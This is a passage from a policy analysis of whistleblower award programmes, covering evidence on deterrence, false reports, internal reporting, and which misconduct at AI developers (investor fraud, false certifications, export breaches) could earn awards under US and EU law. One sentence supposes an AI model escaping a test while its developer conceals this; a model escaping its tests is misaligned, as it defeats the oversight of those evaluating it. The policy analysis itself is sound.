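| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses and told doctors to disguise them in their bills | $600 million | Other outpatient treatments |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spine procedure that they could have had as outpatients | $214 million | Other short hospital stays and outpatient operations |
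| Hospitals admitted emergency patients unnecessarily | $172 million | Hospitals in states where no hospital faced such a suit |

For each fraud, Leder-Luis had to estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. A common method is to combine spending on several treatments the lawsuit didn't affect, weighted so that the combination tracks spending on the affected treatment until the lawsuit, and measure how far the two then diverge. But spending on a fraud often grows so fast that spending on no other treatment resembles it at the time. Leder-Luis therefore also used treatments whose spending had risen in a similar way in other years, and shifted those figures in time to match.

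He estimated that the suits saved Medicare $18.9 billion in the five years after whistleblowers filed them, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements. He subtracted the cost of any other treatment that patients moved to. The saving is so large because hospitals and doctors who were never sued also changed their billing. He put the federal government's costs for whistleblower suits at under $108.5 million in 2018, when the suits recovered $2.1 billion.

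One case probably accounts for most of the saving. Medicare's outlier payments were about $500 million a month when the main suit began, and then fell by more than half. That drop alone amounts to about $15 billion over five years, before discounting. The payment formula that hospitals had exploited applied only until 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may explain part of the drop. Leder-Luis found similar savings using other methods, but these would not separate the effect of a suit from the effect of a rule change in the same months.

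A different problem with the Botox figure is that some of the treatment the suits discouraged may have been good for patients, since the US drug regulator approved Botox for migraine after the settlement.

The four groups were also the biggest successes and make up only about 7 percent of whistleblower settlements in health care, so a typical suit may deter much less. But Leder-Luis counted only savings on the frauds named in the suits, so his total leaves out any other scheme a hospital abandoned after reading about those suits. He also did not estimate what would have happened without awards, when investigators might have found some of these frauds by themselves.

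### False and careless reports

Most qui tam suits fail. Of the 3,269 health care suits in Leder-Luis's data, only 35.7 percent recovered any money. From 1995, about 75 suits settled each year while the annual total kept growing, so nearly all the growth was in suits that recovered nothing. Critics of awards could fairly cite this as a sign that money attracts weak claims.

A suit can fail even if its allegations are true. Some whistleblowers drop valid cases because they cost too much to pursue, and some companies pay to settle cases without merit. Successful suits also recovered much more money over time, with settlements rising from about $81 million in 1995 to over $4 billion in 2012, although a single company paid $1.5 billion of the 2012 total.

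Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, who studied the appeals court rulings, wrote in a 2019 draft that only 30 percent of suits settled, which raised the concern that awards trigger many meritless allegations. By 2021 they had concluded that larger awards do not mainly produce meritless suits. Both statements can be true, because the many failures show that suits are often weak, while the rulings show that somewhat larger awards did not make the average suit weaker.

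Dyck and colleagues offered another test, but it is weak evidence on whether employees invent frauds to earn an award, because the suits it counts were brought by shareholders, not whistleblowers. They reported that 36.7 percent of suits in health care were frivolous, against 57.8 percent in other industries. Their own counts give 13 out of 30 for health care, which is 43 percent, and with so few suits the remaining difference could be chance.

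Evidence from the False Claims Act may also overstate how well a programme like the SEC's works. A qui tam plaintiff cannot represent herself, so she has to persuade a lawyer, who is often paid only if she wins, that the case is worth years of work. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett use a formal model to argue that a system based on courts can produce better information than one based on an agency, where good tips may get lost among bad ones. Sending a tip to the SEC takes little effort or money, and two people have done so repeatedly. Bad tips waste staff time, but that is a different harm from a false accusation that damages an innocent company.

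### Waiting for the damage to grow

A percentage award can give a whistleblower a financial reason to wait while a fraud grows, despite the risk that a colleague reports first. In a poster, Leder-Luis calls these opposing pressures "greater damages" and "priority race".

Some experimental evidence suggests that awards make people more inclined to wait before reporting. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers how they would respond to a fraud that was either above or below the threshold for an SEC award. Those who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to delay. In follow-up interviews, people were confused about whether the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions determined the award, even with the text of the law in front of them. Some may therefore have planned to wait until the fraud reached $1 million, although the threshold applies to the sanctions. Clearer instructions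 could prevent that kind of delay without changing the award.

These participants were describing what they would do in an imaginary company, where waiting carried no risk. Real delays are harder to interpret because an employee may wait out of fear, in the hope that the company will act, or to get more money. The SEC can reduce an award for delay, but researchers can't infer her reason from the reduction.

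Leder-Luis also points out that the government gains when a suit prevents future fraud but pays whistleblowers only for past fraud. A small fraud that would continue for decades may be well worth stopping, yet yield too small an award for anyone to report it. He suggests adding a share of the future savings to the award. This would reward early reports, because they save more, but someone would have to estimate the savings in every case, and whistleblowers and the government would have strong reasons to dispute the estimates.

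### Money and conscience

Some people report misconduct because they think reporting it is right. Paying them might make reporting seem like a sale, to them or to others, and so discourage people who would have reported without an award. Economists call this crowding out.

The appeals court rulings provide some evidence against the idea that awards discourage reporting. Larger awards brought in more suits, so they attracted more people than they put off, if they put off any. But awards were already available in these courts, and people who dislike being paid to report may have stayed away from the start. To measure how many people awards discourage, researchers need to compare people who are offered an award with people who are offered none.

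Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested the effect of rewards in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants worked in an imaginary firm that could profit by breaking the law at the public's expense, and employees could report it. Rewards made employees considerably more likely to report. Some employees also knew that other people could judge their decision, which made them more willing to report when the public understood the harm and less willing when it did not. Rewards did not substantially weaken the effect of expected approval.

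The experiment isolates the motive well because the researchers controlled who was offered money. But it cannot reproduce the loss of a career or of colleagues' friendship, and the university's payments were small. People might feel differently about a prize of several million dollars. The finding that public understanding matters suggests that an employee who reports a harm few people recognise may get less moral support, so a financial incentive may matter more.

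### The British dispute

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British banks and financial markets, advised against paying whistleblowers. They had looked at the American programmes and said there was no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They also expected awards to benefit only a few people, be expensive to administer and undermine companies' own reporting systems. They were concerned that some people might make malicious reports or lure others into misconduct to earn the money.

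The claim that there was no evidence was too strong even when it was made, since a study comparing health care with other industries had been available for several years. That study was small, though, and the SEC had been paying awards for only about two years. Most of the better evidence came later. The regulators' doubts about quality are still partly justified, because the settlement figures from the appeals court study can be explained in more than one way. Their worry about entrapment is difficult to test, because a whistleblower who had provoked an offence would try to hide it.

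Later critics thought the regulators had treated possible dangers as established. In a 2021 survey of the research, Nyreröd and Spagnolo argued that official bodies often repeated objections to rewards that had no empirical support or contradicted the evidence. Spagnolo also worked on the laboratory experiment, so the survey isn't a fully independent judgement of that experiment. In 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, argued for British rewards.

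In November 2025, the British tax authority moved towards the American model by offering informants a share of the extra tax it collects in large cases. Tax evasion is well suited to research because some authorities audit a random sample of taxpayers, which lets them estimate evasion without relying on tips. With such audits from before and after the change, researchers could see whether evasion itself had fallen, rather than infer it from the number of people caught.

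## What the evidence shows about reporting inside companies

Most employees who receive an outside award told their company first, and supporters of awards usually cite this in response to the worry that employees will bypass company hotlines. But it doesn't show how awards affect the many employees who never contact an agency. Data from company hotlines suggest that internal reports are worth preserving, and economic models show how an outside award could increase or reduce them. No published study appears to have measured how awards affect internal reporting in real companies.

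### What award recipients did first

According to an annual report by the SEC (2021), about 60 percent of that year's whistleblower award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. Of those insiders, more than 75 percent had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew about it. Campaigners often use this figure to say that three-quarters of SEC award recipients raised their concerns internally before going to the agency. However, it covers only insiders, and it includes any who told nobody but believed that their manager knew.

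There were 108 recipients that year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022). About 65 were insiders, and about 49 of those, or 45 percent of all recipients, fit the SEC's description. The outsiders, who would seldom have had an internal channel to use, included defrauded investors and people who worked elsewhere in the same industry.

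Other counts of employees gave similar results. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies, including 22 employees of the companies they sued. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for awards, produced a larger count while the SEC was writing its rules. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) cites both counts and an SEC figure from 2017. The SEC (2019) gave a count for a year with very few awards.

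| People counted | Share who reported internally first |
|---|---|
| Employees who sued drug companies, in cases settled from 2001 to 2009 | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Employees who filed qui tam suits from 2007 to 2010 | 96 of 107 (90%) |
| Employees among SEC award recipients, 2017 report | About 83%, including those who believed the company knew |
| All SEC award recipients, fiscal 2019 | 7 of 8 |
| Insiders among SEC award recipients, fiscal 2021 | More than 75%, including those who believed the company knew |

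A case against Pfizer followed this pattern. An employee told the company that it was marketing its drug Bextra for uses that the US drug regulator had declined to approve because of safety concerns. The company kept doing so, so he brought a qui tam suit. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, and he received about $51.5 million.

Iwasaki suggests two reasons why people report internally first. A compliance office will look into a suspicion, whereas an agency with limited staff wants specific and credible evidence, which takes time to collect. Many employees also want the harm to stop, and an internal report may stop it sooner.

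### Why these counts do not settle the question

All these counts leave out employees whose companies fixed the problem, because those employees had no reason to report it outside the company. The counts also lack a comparison group of similar employees who had no prospect of an award.

Suppose 1,000 employees notice a fraud. The invented numbers below show what an agency might see before and after it starts paying awards.

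| | Before awards | After awards |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report internally | 600 | 570 |
| Of those, employees whose company does nothing | 200 | 190 |
| Of those, employees who then go to the agency | 40 | 160 |
| Employees who go straight to the agency | 10 | 40 |
| Share of the agency's sources who reported internally first | 80% | 80% |

In this example, the awards led 30 people to go to the agency without first reporting to their company. The awards also encouraged many others to go to the agency after their company had ignored them, so the share of the agency's whistleblowers who had reported internally first stayed at 80 percent. With different numbers, that share could stay the same while internal reporting grew.

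The drug-industry interviews are also weak evidence on whether the race to file discourages internal reporting, because Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people whose suits had ended in settlements. Those 18 employees reported internally even though the False Claims Act has no lookback and a colleague could have filed first. An employee who told her company, waited, and then lost her place to a colleague would probably not be among them.

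Changes in the share over time are also hard to interpret. It was about 80 percent in 2015, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* (2015), and 83 percent in 2017. Cleary Gottlieb noted that a larger proportion of successful insiders in 2021 had not reported internally. But the SEC had paid only 46 people in total by 2017, so even if all of them had been employees, chance could easily explain a fall from 83 percent to just over 75 percent.

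The SEC left later figures out of its report for fiscal 2022. In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt (2023) found that every earlier report since the programme's first days had included such figures, and he called the 2022 report the least transparent in the agency's history. The fiscal 2025 report doesn't give the share either.

### What companies lose when they lose internal reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a firm that provides reporting systems. They compared companies that used their systems heavily with companies that used them less.

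Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, cites the same research as linking more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines. In an interview for FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, Welch said these companies were also more profitable and had fewer employees report to regulators.

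Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company has more misconduct. Yet some leadership teams have had the stated goal of receiving no reports at all, according to an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotlines. A company can achieve that without reducing misconduct, by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

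If internal reports prevent lawsuits, awards that draw reports away from companies harm those companies and perhaps the public. But good management could explain both findings. A well-run company may have employees who trust the hotline and also commit fewer offences. If so, losing some reports would not by itself lead to more lawsuits. Every company in the data had also bought a reporting system, so the comparison is weak evidence about companies without one.

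The research also cannot show how important the reports diverted by an award would be. Hotlines receive complaints about theft and harassment as well as falsified accounts, but the SEC pays only for reports of securities violations. Losing one report of a large accounting fraud could matter more than losing hundreds of others.

For the same reason, comparing total hotline volumes before and after the SEC's rules took effect in August 2011 would be a poor test. Suppose 3 percent of hotline complaints concern accounting and the prospect of an award diverts a fifth of those. Total volume would fall by only 0.6 percent, which an advertising campaign for the hotline or a rise in harassment complaints could easily hide. A useful comparison would have to separate out the complaints that could earn an award.

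### How an outside award can increase internal reporting

In Iwasaki's model, an employee sees that her company is about to commit a crime, or is already committing one. She can report it to an honest compliance department, and doing so makes the crime less profitable. The company then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, she can report it to the government and seek an award. She cares about the harm from the crime, so she benefits if her internal report prevents it, but she then loses the chance of an award.

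In this model, nobody reports to the government without an award, because doing so would leave them worse off. With no threat of an outside report, the company commits the crime whatever its compliance department does, so reporting internally is pointless. A moderate award makes an outside report a real threat. Combined with the compliance department's measures, that threat may persuade the company to stop, which makes internal reporting worthwhile. If the award is very large, the employee prefers to let the crime go ahead and report it to the government for the money.

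Let *R* be the award she can expect, *h* the harm from the crime and *θ* the fraction of that harm that she feels as her own loss. Her cost of reporting outside is equally likely to be anything from zero to *C*. If the company's profit from the crime and her cost of reporting internally vary in the same even way, internal reporting is most likely when

*R* = √(⅔ × *C* × *θ* × *h*).

If employees care more about the harm, or could lose more by reporting outside, the award can therefore be larger before it starts to discourage internal reporting. The results below come from applying Iwasaki's equations to his numerical example, with amounts in arbitrary units.

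| Expected award | Chance of an internal report | Chance of an outside report if the crime goes ahead | Chance that the crime goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| 10 | 21% | 77% | 53% |
| 13 | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| 16 | 8% | 100% | 46% |
| 18.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Internal reporting peaks at an award of about 10, but Iwasaki calculates that 13 is best for society. Raising the award from 10 to 13 slightly reduces internal reporting but makes an outside report certain, so the company commits fewer crimes overall. Above 13, a larger award can't make an outside report any more likely and only discourages internal reports, so crime rises again.

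The first row is unrealistic, since people reported internally long before the SEC paid awards. Iwasaki therefore assumes that the authorities sometimes discover a crime on their own. Under that assumption, some employees report internally even without an award, and a small award still increases their number as long as the authorities rarely find crimes without help.

The assumption that the compliance department is honest is harder to relax. If its head answers to the executive who planned the crime, an internal report may only warn him. An employee may also give up less by reporting internally than she does in the model. Agencies punish past offences, so if her report stops a fraud that has already run for three years, she may still earn an award for those years.

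### Better hotlines or less information

Companies may also respond to outside awards by changing their reporting systems. Most of the additional internal reports they could gain would come from employees who would otherwise have told nobody. Suppose 100 employees notice a fraud and, without an award, 40 tell the company and 60 tell nobody. An award leads 8 of the 40 to go straight to an agency. The company, worried about losing more reports, introduces an anonymous hotline and investigates faster, and 12 of the silent 60 now report internally. The company receives 44 internal reports instead of 40.

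The evidence that companies respond in this way is indirect. Zhu and Wiedman found that companies' accounting became less aggressive after Dodd-Frank, which suggests that managers reacted to the SEC's programme, but not that they improved their hotlines.

Managers could also protect themselves by telling employees less. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng modelled a manager who discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. In their model, when awards are moderate, the manager shares the information and the worker usually fixes the defect. When awards are very large, the worker becomes more likely to report it, so the manager keeps it secret. According to the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, reports to regulators then fall too, because workers no longer know what is wrong.

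Zheng uses the blood-testing company Theranos to illustrate the danger. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices, making it hard for employees to see the scale of the problem. The case shows how secrecy can prolong harm, but it doesn't show that fear of whistleblower awards caused the secrecy. Like Iwasaki's model, Zheng's shows a possible effect but not how often it occurs.

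### What people say they would do

Researchers also surveyed US adults about this choice, asking them to imagine working for a car company that sold cars with illegal emissions. They could report the misconduct internally at once, but might need a month to collect enough evidence for the authorities. If the internal report stopped it, they would lose the chance of an award.

The researchers used a separate test to identify participants who cared about other people's gains as well as their own. Of these, 61 percent said they would always report internally, even if it cost them an award, compared with 46 percent of the more self-interested participants. The remaining 39 and 54 percent overstate the effect of the money, because some people in both groups were unlikely to report internally anyway. Before hearing about awards, 87 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second had said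 they would probably report internally. If these included everyone who later answered "always", about a quarter of each group might forgo internal reporting for a large enough award.

Respondents were guessing how they would act in a situation that few of them had faced. Still, their answers suggest that awards could discourage a sizeable minority from reporting internally without affecting most people. An award also may not need to be enormous to attract outside reports. Of the respondents who would not have gone to the authorities without an award, 73 percent said they would do so for $200,000.

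Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys to compare legal ways of encouraging reports, and found that under some conditions money weakened people's moral motivation to report. This differs from diversion, in which employees report to an agency instead of their company, because an employee who no longer feels a duty to report may tell nobody. Designers who want to protect internal reporting therefore need to know whether missing reports went to an agency or were never made.

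### Rewards from the employer

An employer could compete with outside awards by paying for internal reports itself. Stikeleather's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing*, studies such payments. They would rarely match a large SEC award, but they do not have to, because an employee can accept $20,000 from her company and still send the SEC a tip within 120 days. The bonus gives her a reason to tell the company first, which may be enough.

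A company that paid an employee to stay away from the SEC would probably break the agency's Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from hindering contact with its staff about a possible violation. The SEC had brought 14 cases under the rule by its 2021 report. In one, Guggenheim Securities had told employees not to contact any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department.

Iwasaki thinks companies should consider bonuses but should first build a system that investigates promptly and protects people from retaliation. Many employees already want to report internally for reasons other than money. A bonus will not help much if they expect their manager to find out who complained.

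### Testing the race and the lookback

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the first-to-report rule or the lookback. Even a good estimate of how awards affect internal reporting would not show how much of the effect comes from the race in the two-colleague game, or how much a lookback reduces it.

One reason is that the SEC's programme and the Justice Department's pilot have both had a lookback from the start, so researchers cannot compare years with and without one. The car-safety programme has no lookback, but it normally requires an internal report, so comparing it with the SEC's programme would mix the effect of the lookback with the effect of that requirement.

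The SEC could get some evidence on whether the 120-day lookback influences employees by counting the days between each employee's internal report and later report to the agency. If it does, many tips should arrive shortly before day 120 and few shortly after. If tips continue at the same rate past day 120, employees probably do not know about the deadline or do not care about it. The SEC would need these dates from everyone who had reported internally, not only from those relying on the lookback. Even then, it would learn only about the timing of outside reports, not about employees who skipped the internal one.

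Hotline providers could supply the missing evidence by comparing accounting complaints at listed companies, where SEC awards are widely available, with those at private companies, where they are less so. If these complaints rose by 5 percent at listed companies after 2011 and by 15 percent at private ones, listed companies might have received about 9 percent fewer than they would have without the awards. Harassment complaints, which earn no SEC award, would show whether listed companies' hotlines had changed for some other reason.

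Researchers could separate the effect of the race to report first from the effect of the award with an experiment in which two participants discover the same misconduct. Everyone would have the same chance of a reward for reporting outside, and the company would fix a known share of the problems reported internally. In some pairs, only the first outside reporter could be paid. In others, the second could also earn something for useful evidence. Half of each group would have a lookback. If 30 percent reported internally first without the lookback and 50 percent did with it, the lookback would account for the 20-point difference. Researchers could measure the effect of the award by adding pairs with no reward.

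The percentages might not apply to real companies, but the experiment could still show whether people understand a lookback well enough to rely on it. The argument for the rule is based on the assumption that they do.

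## Which misconduct at an AI developer could earn an award today

Being first to report matters only to an employee whose information could earn an award. No American programme pays for reports of dangerous AI as such. An employee of an AI developer could earn an award if the company had lied to its investors, lied to the government as a customer, or committed one of a limited range of crimes. The authorities would also have to collect money for the misconduct.

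In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company releases a dangerous model and misdescribes its test results. The SEC cannot punish the release, but it could punish the misdescription if that misled people who bought the company's shares. The whistleblower's award would then be a share of what the company paid for misleading investors, regardless of how much damage the model did.

### Misleading investors about capability or safety

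Securities law forbids false statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, because both sell shares.

Most AI cases so far have concerned "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a product's AI does or claiming to use AI that does not exist. Legal 500 cites two investment advisers that settled with the SEC over such claims. They paid a combined $400,000 in 2024, too little for a whistleblower award.

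In a larger case in April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers overseas had completed the purchases by hand. An insider whose tip led to a case of that size might receive several million dollars if the founder still had the money.

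A lie about safety would be harder to punish than a lie about capability. Investigators can find out whether software or people placed an order, but a claim that a model is "safe" is largely an opinion. A specific falsehood, such as a false count of the dangerous requests a model refused in testing, would be easier to prove. Investigators would also have to show that the lie mattered to investors. That is easy if the true result would have delayed a launch or lost the company a big customer, but harder if the danger is to outsiders and the company expects to keep making money.

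The SEC has also brought few cases of this kind lately. By March 2026, Debevoise had counted only one AI-related fraud case under the agency's current chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC did set up a unit in February 2025 for fraud involving new technologies. SEC examiners also now check what financial firms such as investment advisers claim about their AI, but these firms mostly use AI rather than develop it.

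An employee's information may still be useful to the SEC after this policy ends. A new president takes office in January 2029, and the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could act until November 2031 on a false statement made in November 2026.

Confidentiality agreements can violate the SEC's Rule 21F-17. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case over those agreements, and Debevoise reports that the agency now puts less emphasis on such cases.

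### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June. Google and Meta have been public companies for years.

OpenAI is still private. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that the company had sent the SEC its draft documents in June. In December it still hoped to list the following year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

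The SEC's fraud rules apply to a company even before it lists its shares, but listing greatly increases the number of statements that could break them. A listed company has to publish a prospectus, regular accounts and reports of important events. An employee can compare each with what she sees at work.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Such warnings normally protect a company from later complaints, but the Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If a developer warned that its models might one day escape a test and concealed that one already had, an employee who knew could earn an award by reporting it to the SEC.

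A stock market listing also brings Sarbanes-Oxley protection for people who report only to their employer. Anthropic's employees gained it in November, and OpenAI's probably still lack it. It may also cover outside testers, because the Supreme Court has extended it to the employees of a public company's contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A tester whose organisation has an unpaid partnership with the developer would have a weaker claim.

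OpenAI's position shows that a tip can prevent investors from being misled without earning an award. Suppose an employee of a company preparing to list tells the SEC that its draft prospectus leaves out a serious incident. SEC staff ask about the incident, and the company discloses it before investors buy shares. The employee receives nothing, because the company misled no one and therefore pays no sanction. She would have had a better chance of an award if she had waited until after the sale to report the omission.

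### Lying to the government as a customer

The False Claims Act applies when a company lies to get federal money or to avoid paying what it owes the government. Legal 500 suggests that AI washing could fall under it, but only where the government pays for the product. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) contracts worth up to $200 million each.

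No whistleblower seems to have won a qui tam case over a frontier model yet, and the closest precedents concern computer security. In 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses while saying the systems met the required standards. The Justice Department's case did not depend on whether anyone had broken into the machines. The former employee who brought the suit received $1.9 million.

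A developer could face a similar claim if it falsely told an agency that it had tested a model for a particular failure or that it kept the model on secure servers. The claim would not require any dangerous behaviour to have occurred, so the Act is more useful for preventing AI accidents than its history suggests.

Suppose an agency pays $40 million for a model after the developer falsely certifies that it ran a security test. If the model is useless without the test, the developer may owe three times the price, or $120 million. If the model works but the missing test lowered its value by $5 million, the developer may owe three times that loss, or $15 million. A whistleblower's 20 percent share would be $24 million in the first case and $3 million in the second, before any additional penalties.

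The employee must also show that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in 2016. If officials keep paying after they learn the truth, that is strong evidence that the lie didn't matter. An agency that badly wants a powerful model may well keep using it after learning that the developer skipped a test, which would weaken the employee's case.

### Sanctions, smuggled chips and exported models

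An AI company would break US sanctions if it sold a blacklisted weapons maker access to its models. The Treasury pays awards for tips about sanctions breaches and money laundering, on terms much like the SEC's. The Justice Department's pilot also covers sanctions offences.

Export controls, which restrict where particular technology may go, are legally separate from sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular people and countries. Smuggling advanced AI chips to China usually breaks export controls. The Commerce Department enforces those controls and has no award programme.

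A whistleblower may still be paid through one of two existing routes described in National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. One is the Justice Department's pilot, which, according to the article, covers export offences. The other is the False Claims Act, which covers companies that evade tariffs, for example by lying about where imported servers were made. The article presents the view of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it may overstate their chances.

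The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would fill the gap. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a programme in the Commerce Department's export bureau that would pay 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects, from a fund financed by those fines. The bill would also do several things that SEC whistleblowers might envy:

- A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days.
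- The whistleblower would receive an update every 30 days while the investigation continued.
- Employers could not punish staff who lawfully reported a breach.

Non-US citizens could claim awards, according to Cleary Gottlieb, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. People linked to terrorism or on sanctions lists could not claim awards, nor could federal employees for what they learn in their official work.

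The maximum civil fine for an export breach is generally twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. An award would depend on the bureau collecting the fine, which may be very hard when smugglers work through foreign shell companies.

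The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and the House does not appear to have voted on it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Most people with evidence of chip smuggling work for chip sellers, server makers and shipping firms, since AI developers mainly buy chips. But the bill covers breaches of export control law generally, and the government has already applied that law to models. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but kept the option of reconsidering. If it reimposed them, an engineer who knew that her company was secretly serving a restricted model to foreign customers could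 report it under the bill.

### Protected but unpaid

Three measures deal directly with AI and would protect people who report, but would not pay them. The table compares their terms, drawing on Cleary Gottlieb, Gitau and colleagues, and the laws' provisions on fines.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of certain safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
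| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond appropriately to substantial and specific dangers, and security gaps through which others could acquire AI technology |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders and legal costs | Varies between member states | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |
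| Largest fine for the underlying misconduct | $1 million per violation | For general-purpose models, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None |
| Award | None | None | None |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Protection for reports since 2 August 2026 | Pending |

Bullock and Arnold published their example before SB 53 became law, and the law has changed the answer. Large developers must now publish their safety protocols and follow them, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The imagined company's release would still be lawful, but its false account of the tests could break California law. Even if California paid awards at the SEC's highest rate, the maximum fine of $1 million would yield only $300,000. That fine would also fail to meet the SEC's threshold for awards, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million.

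SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers a safety researcher, but probably not a sales engineer who sees the same test results. She can rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of any law. That law now covers more of what she might want to report, because SB 53 made some safety failures illegal, but it still doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

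The European Union could impose much larger fines. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. At that rate, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion. A 10 percent share of that fine would be almost $100 million, but no employee could claim any part of it.

The EU offers an easy way to report. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches to its AI Office, without first going to a national authority. Until August 2026, EU law protected people who used it from retaliation only if their report also concerned a subject such as product safety or privacy. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law may do little to protect her if an American employer dismisses her.

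The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect both the safety researcher and the sales engineer, regardless of job title. An employee could report to a supervisor with authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. She would need only a reasonable belief that she was reporting a violation. To win a retaliation case, she would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. She would usually have six years to complain, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley.

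The bill protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, even if the company broke no law, but an employee may have to show both that the danger was real and that the response was poor. Gitau and colleagues think judges would take years to settle what the phrase means. Until then, an employer could claim that almost any response, such as a meeting or a new warning label, was appropriate. The bill doesn't cover breaches of state law, so an employee who reported that her company had ignored SB 53 would have to rely on the part about dangers.

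Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three Democrats and two Republicans, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill. In late September 2026, according to Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill is still pending and has the same January deadline as the chip bill.

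### New York, Illinois and the House bills

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. Under this law, which Debevoise lists among those that AI companies should prepare for, an AI developer's staff in New York may have better protection for such reports than most of their colleagues in California. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a law on frontier models. Neither state appears to offer awards for reporting breaches of these laws.

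Congress may override all three states' laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first published as a single draft in June 2026 and then split into separate bills. For three years, the package would block state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. Eleven of the bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September.

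The part about severe risks, called the FRONTIER Act, is before a different committee. It would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined package in December.

The June draft had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau and colleagues. A company that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million, far more than under state law and enough to fund a substantial award. However, the published descriptions of the package mention no award programme. The package's immediate effect on employees would be to turn more safety failures into breaches of federal law, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would then cover. Its effect on the internal reporting channels that SB 53 requires is less clear.

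### Danger without a fine

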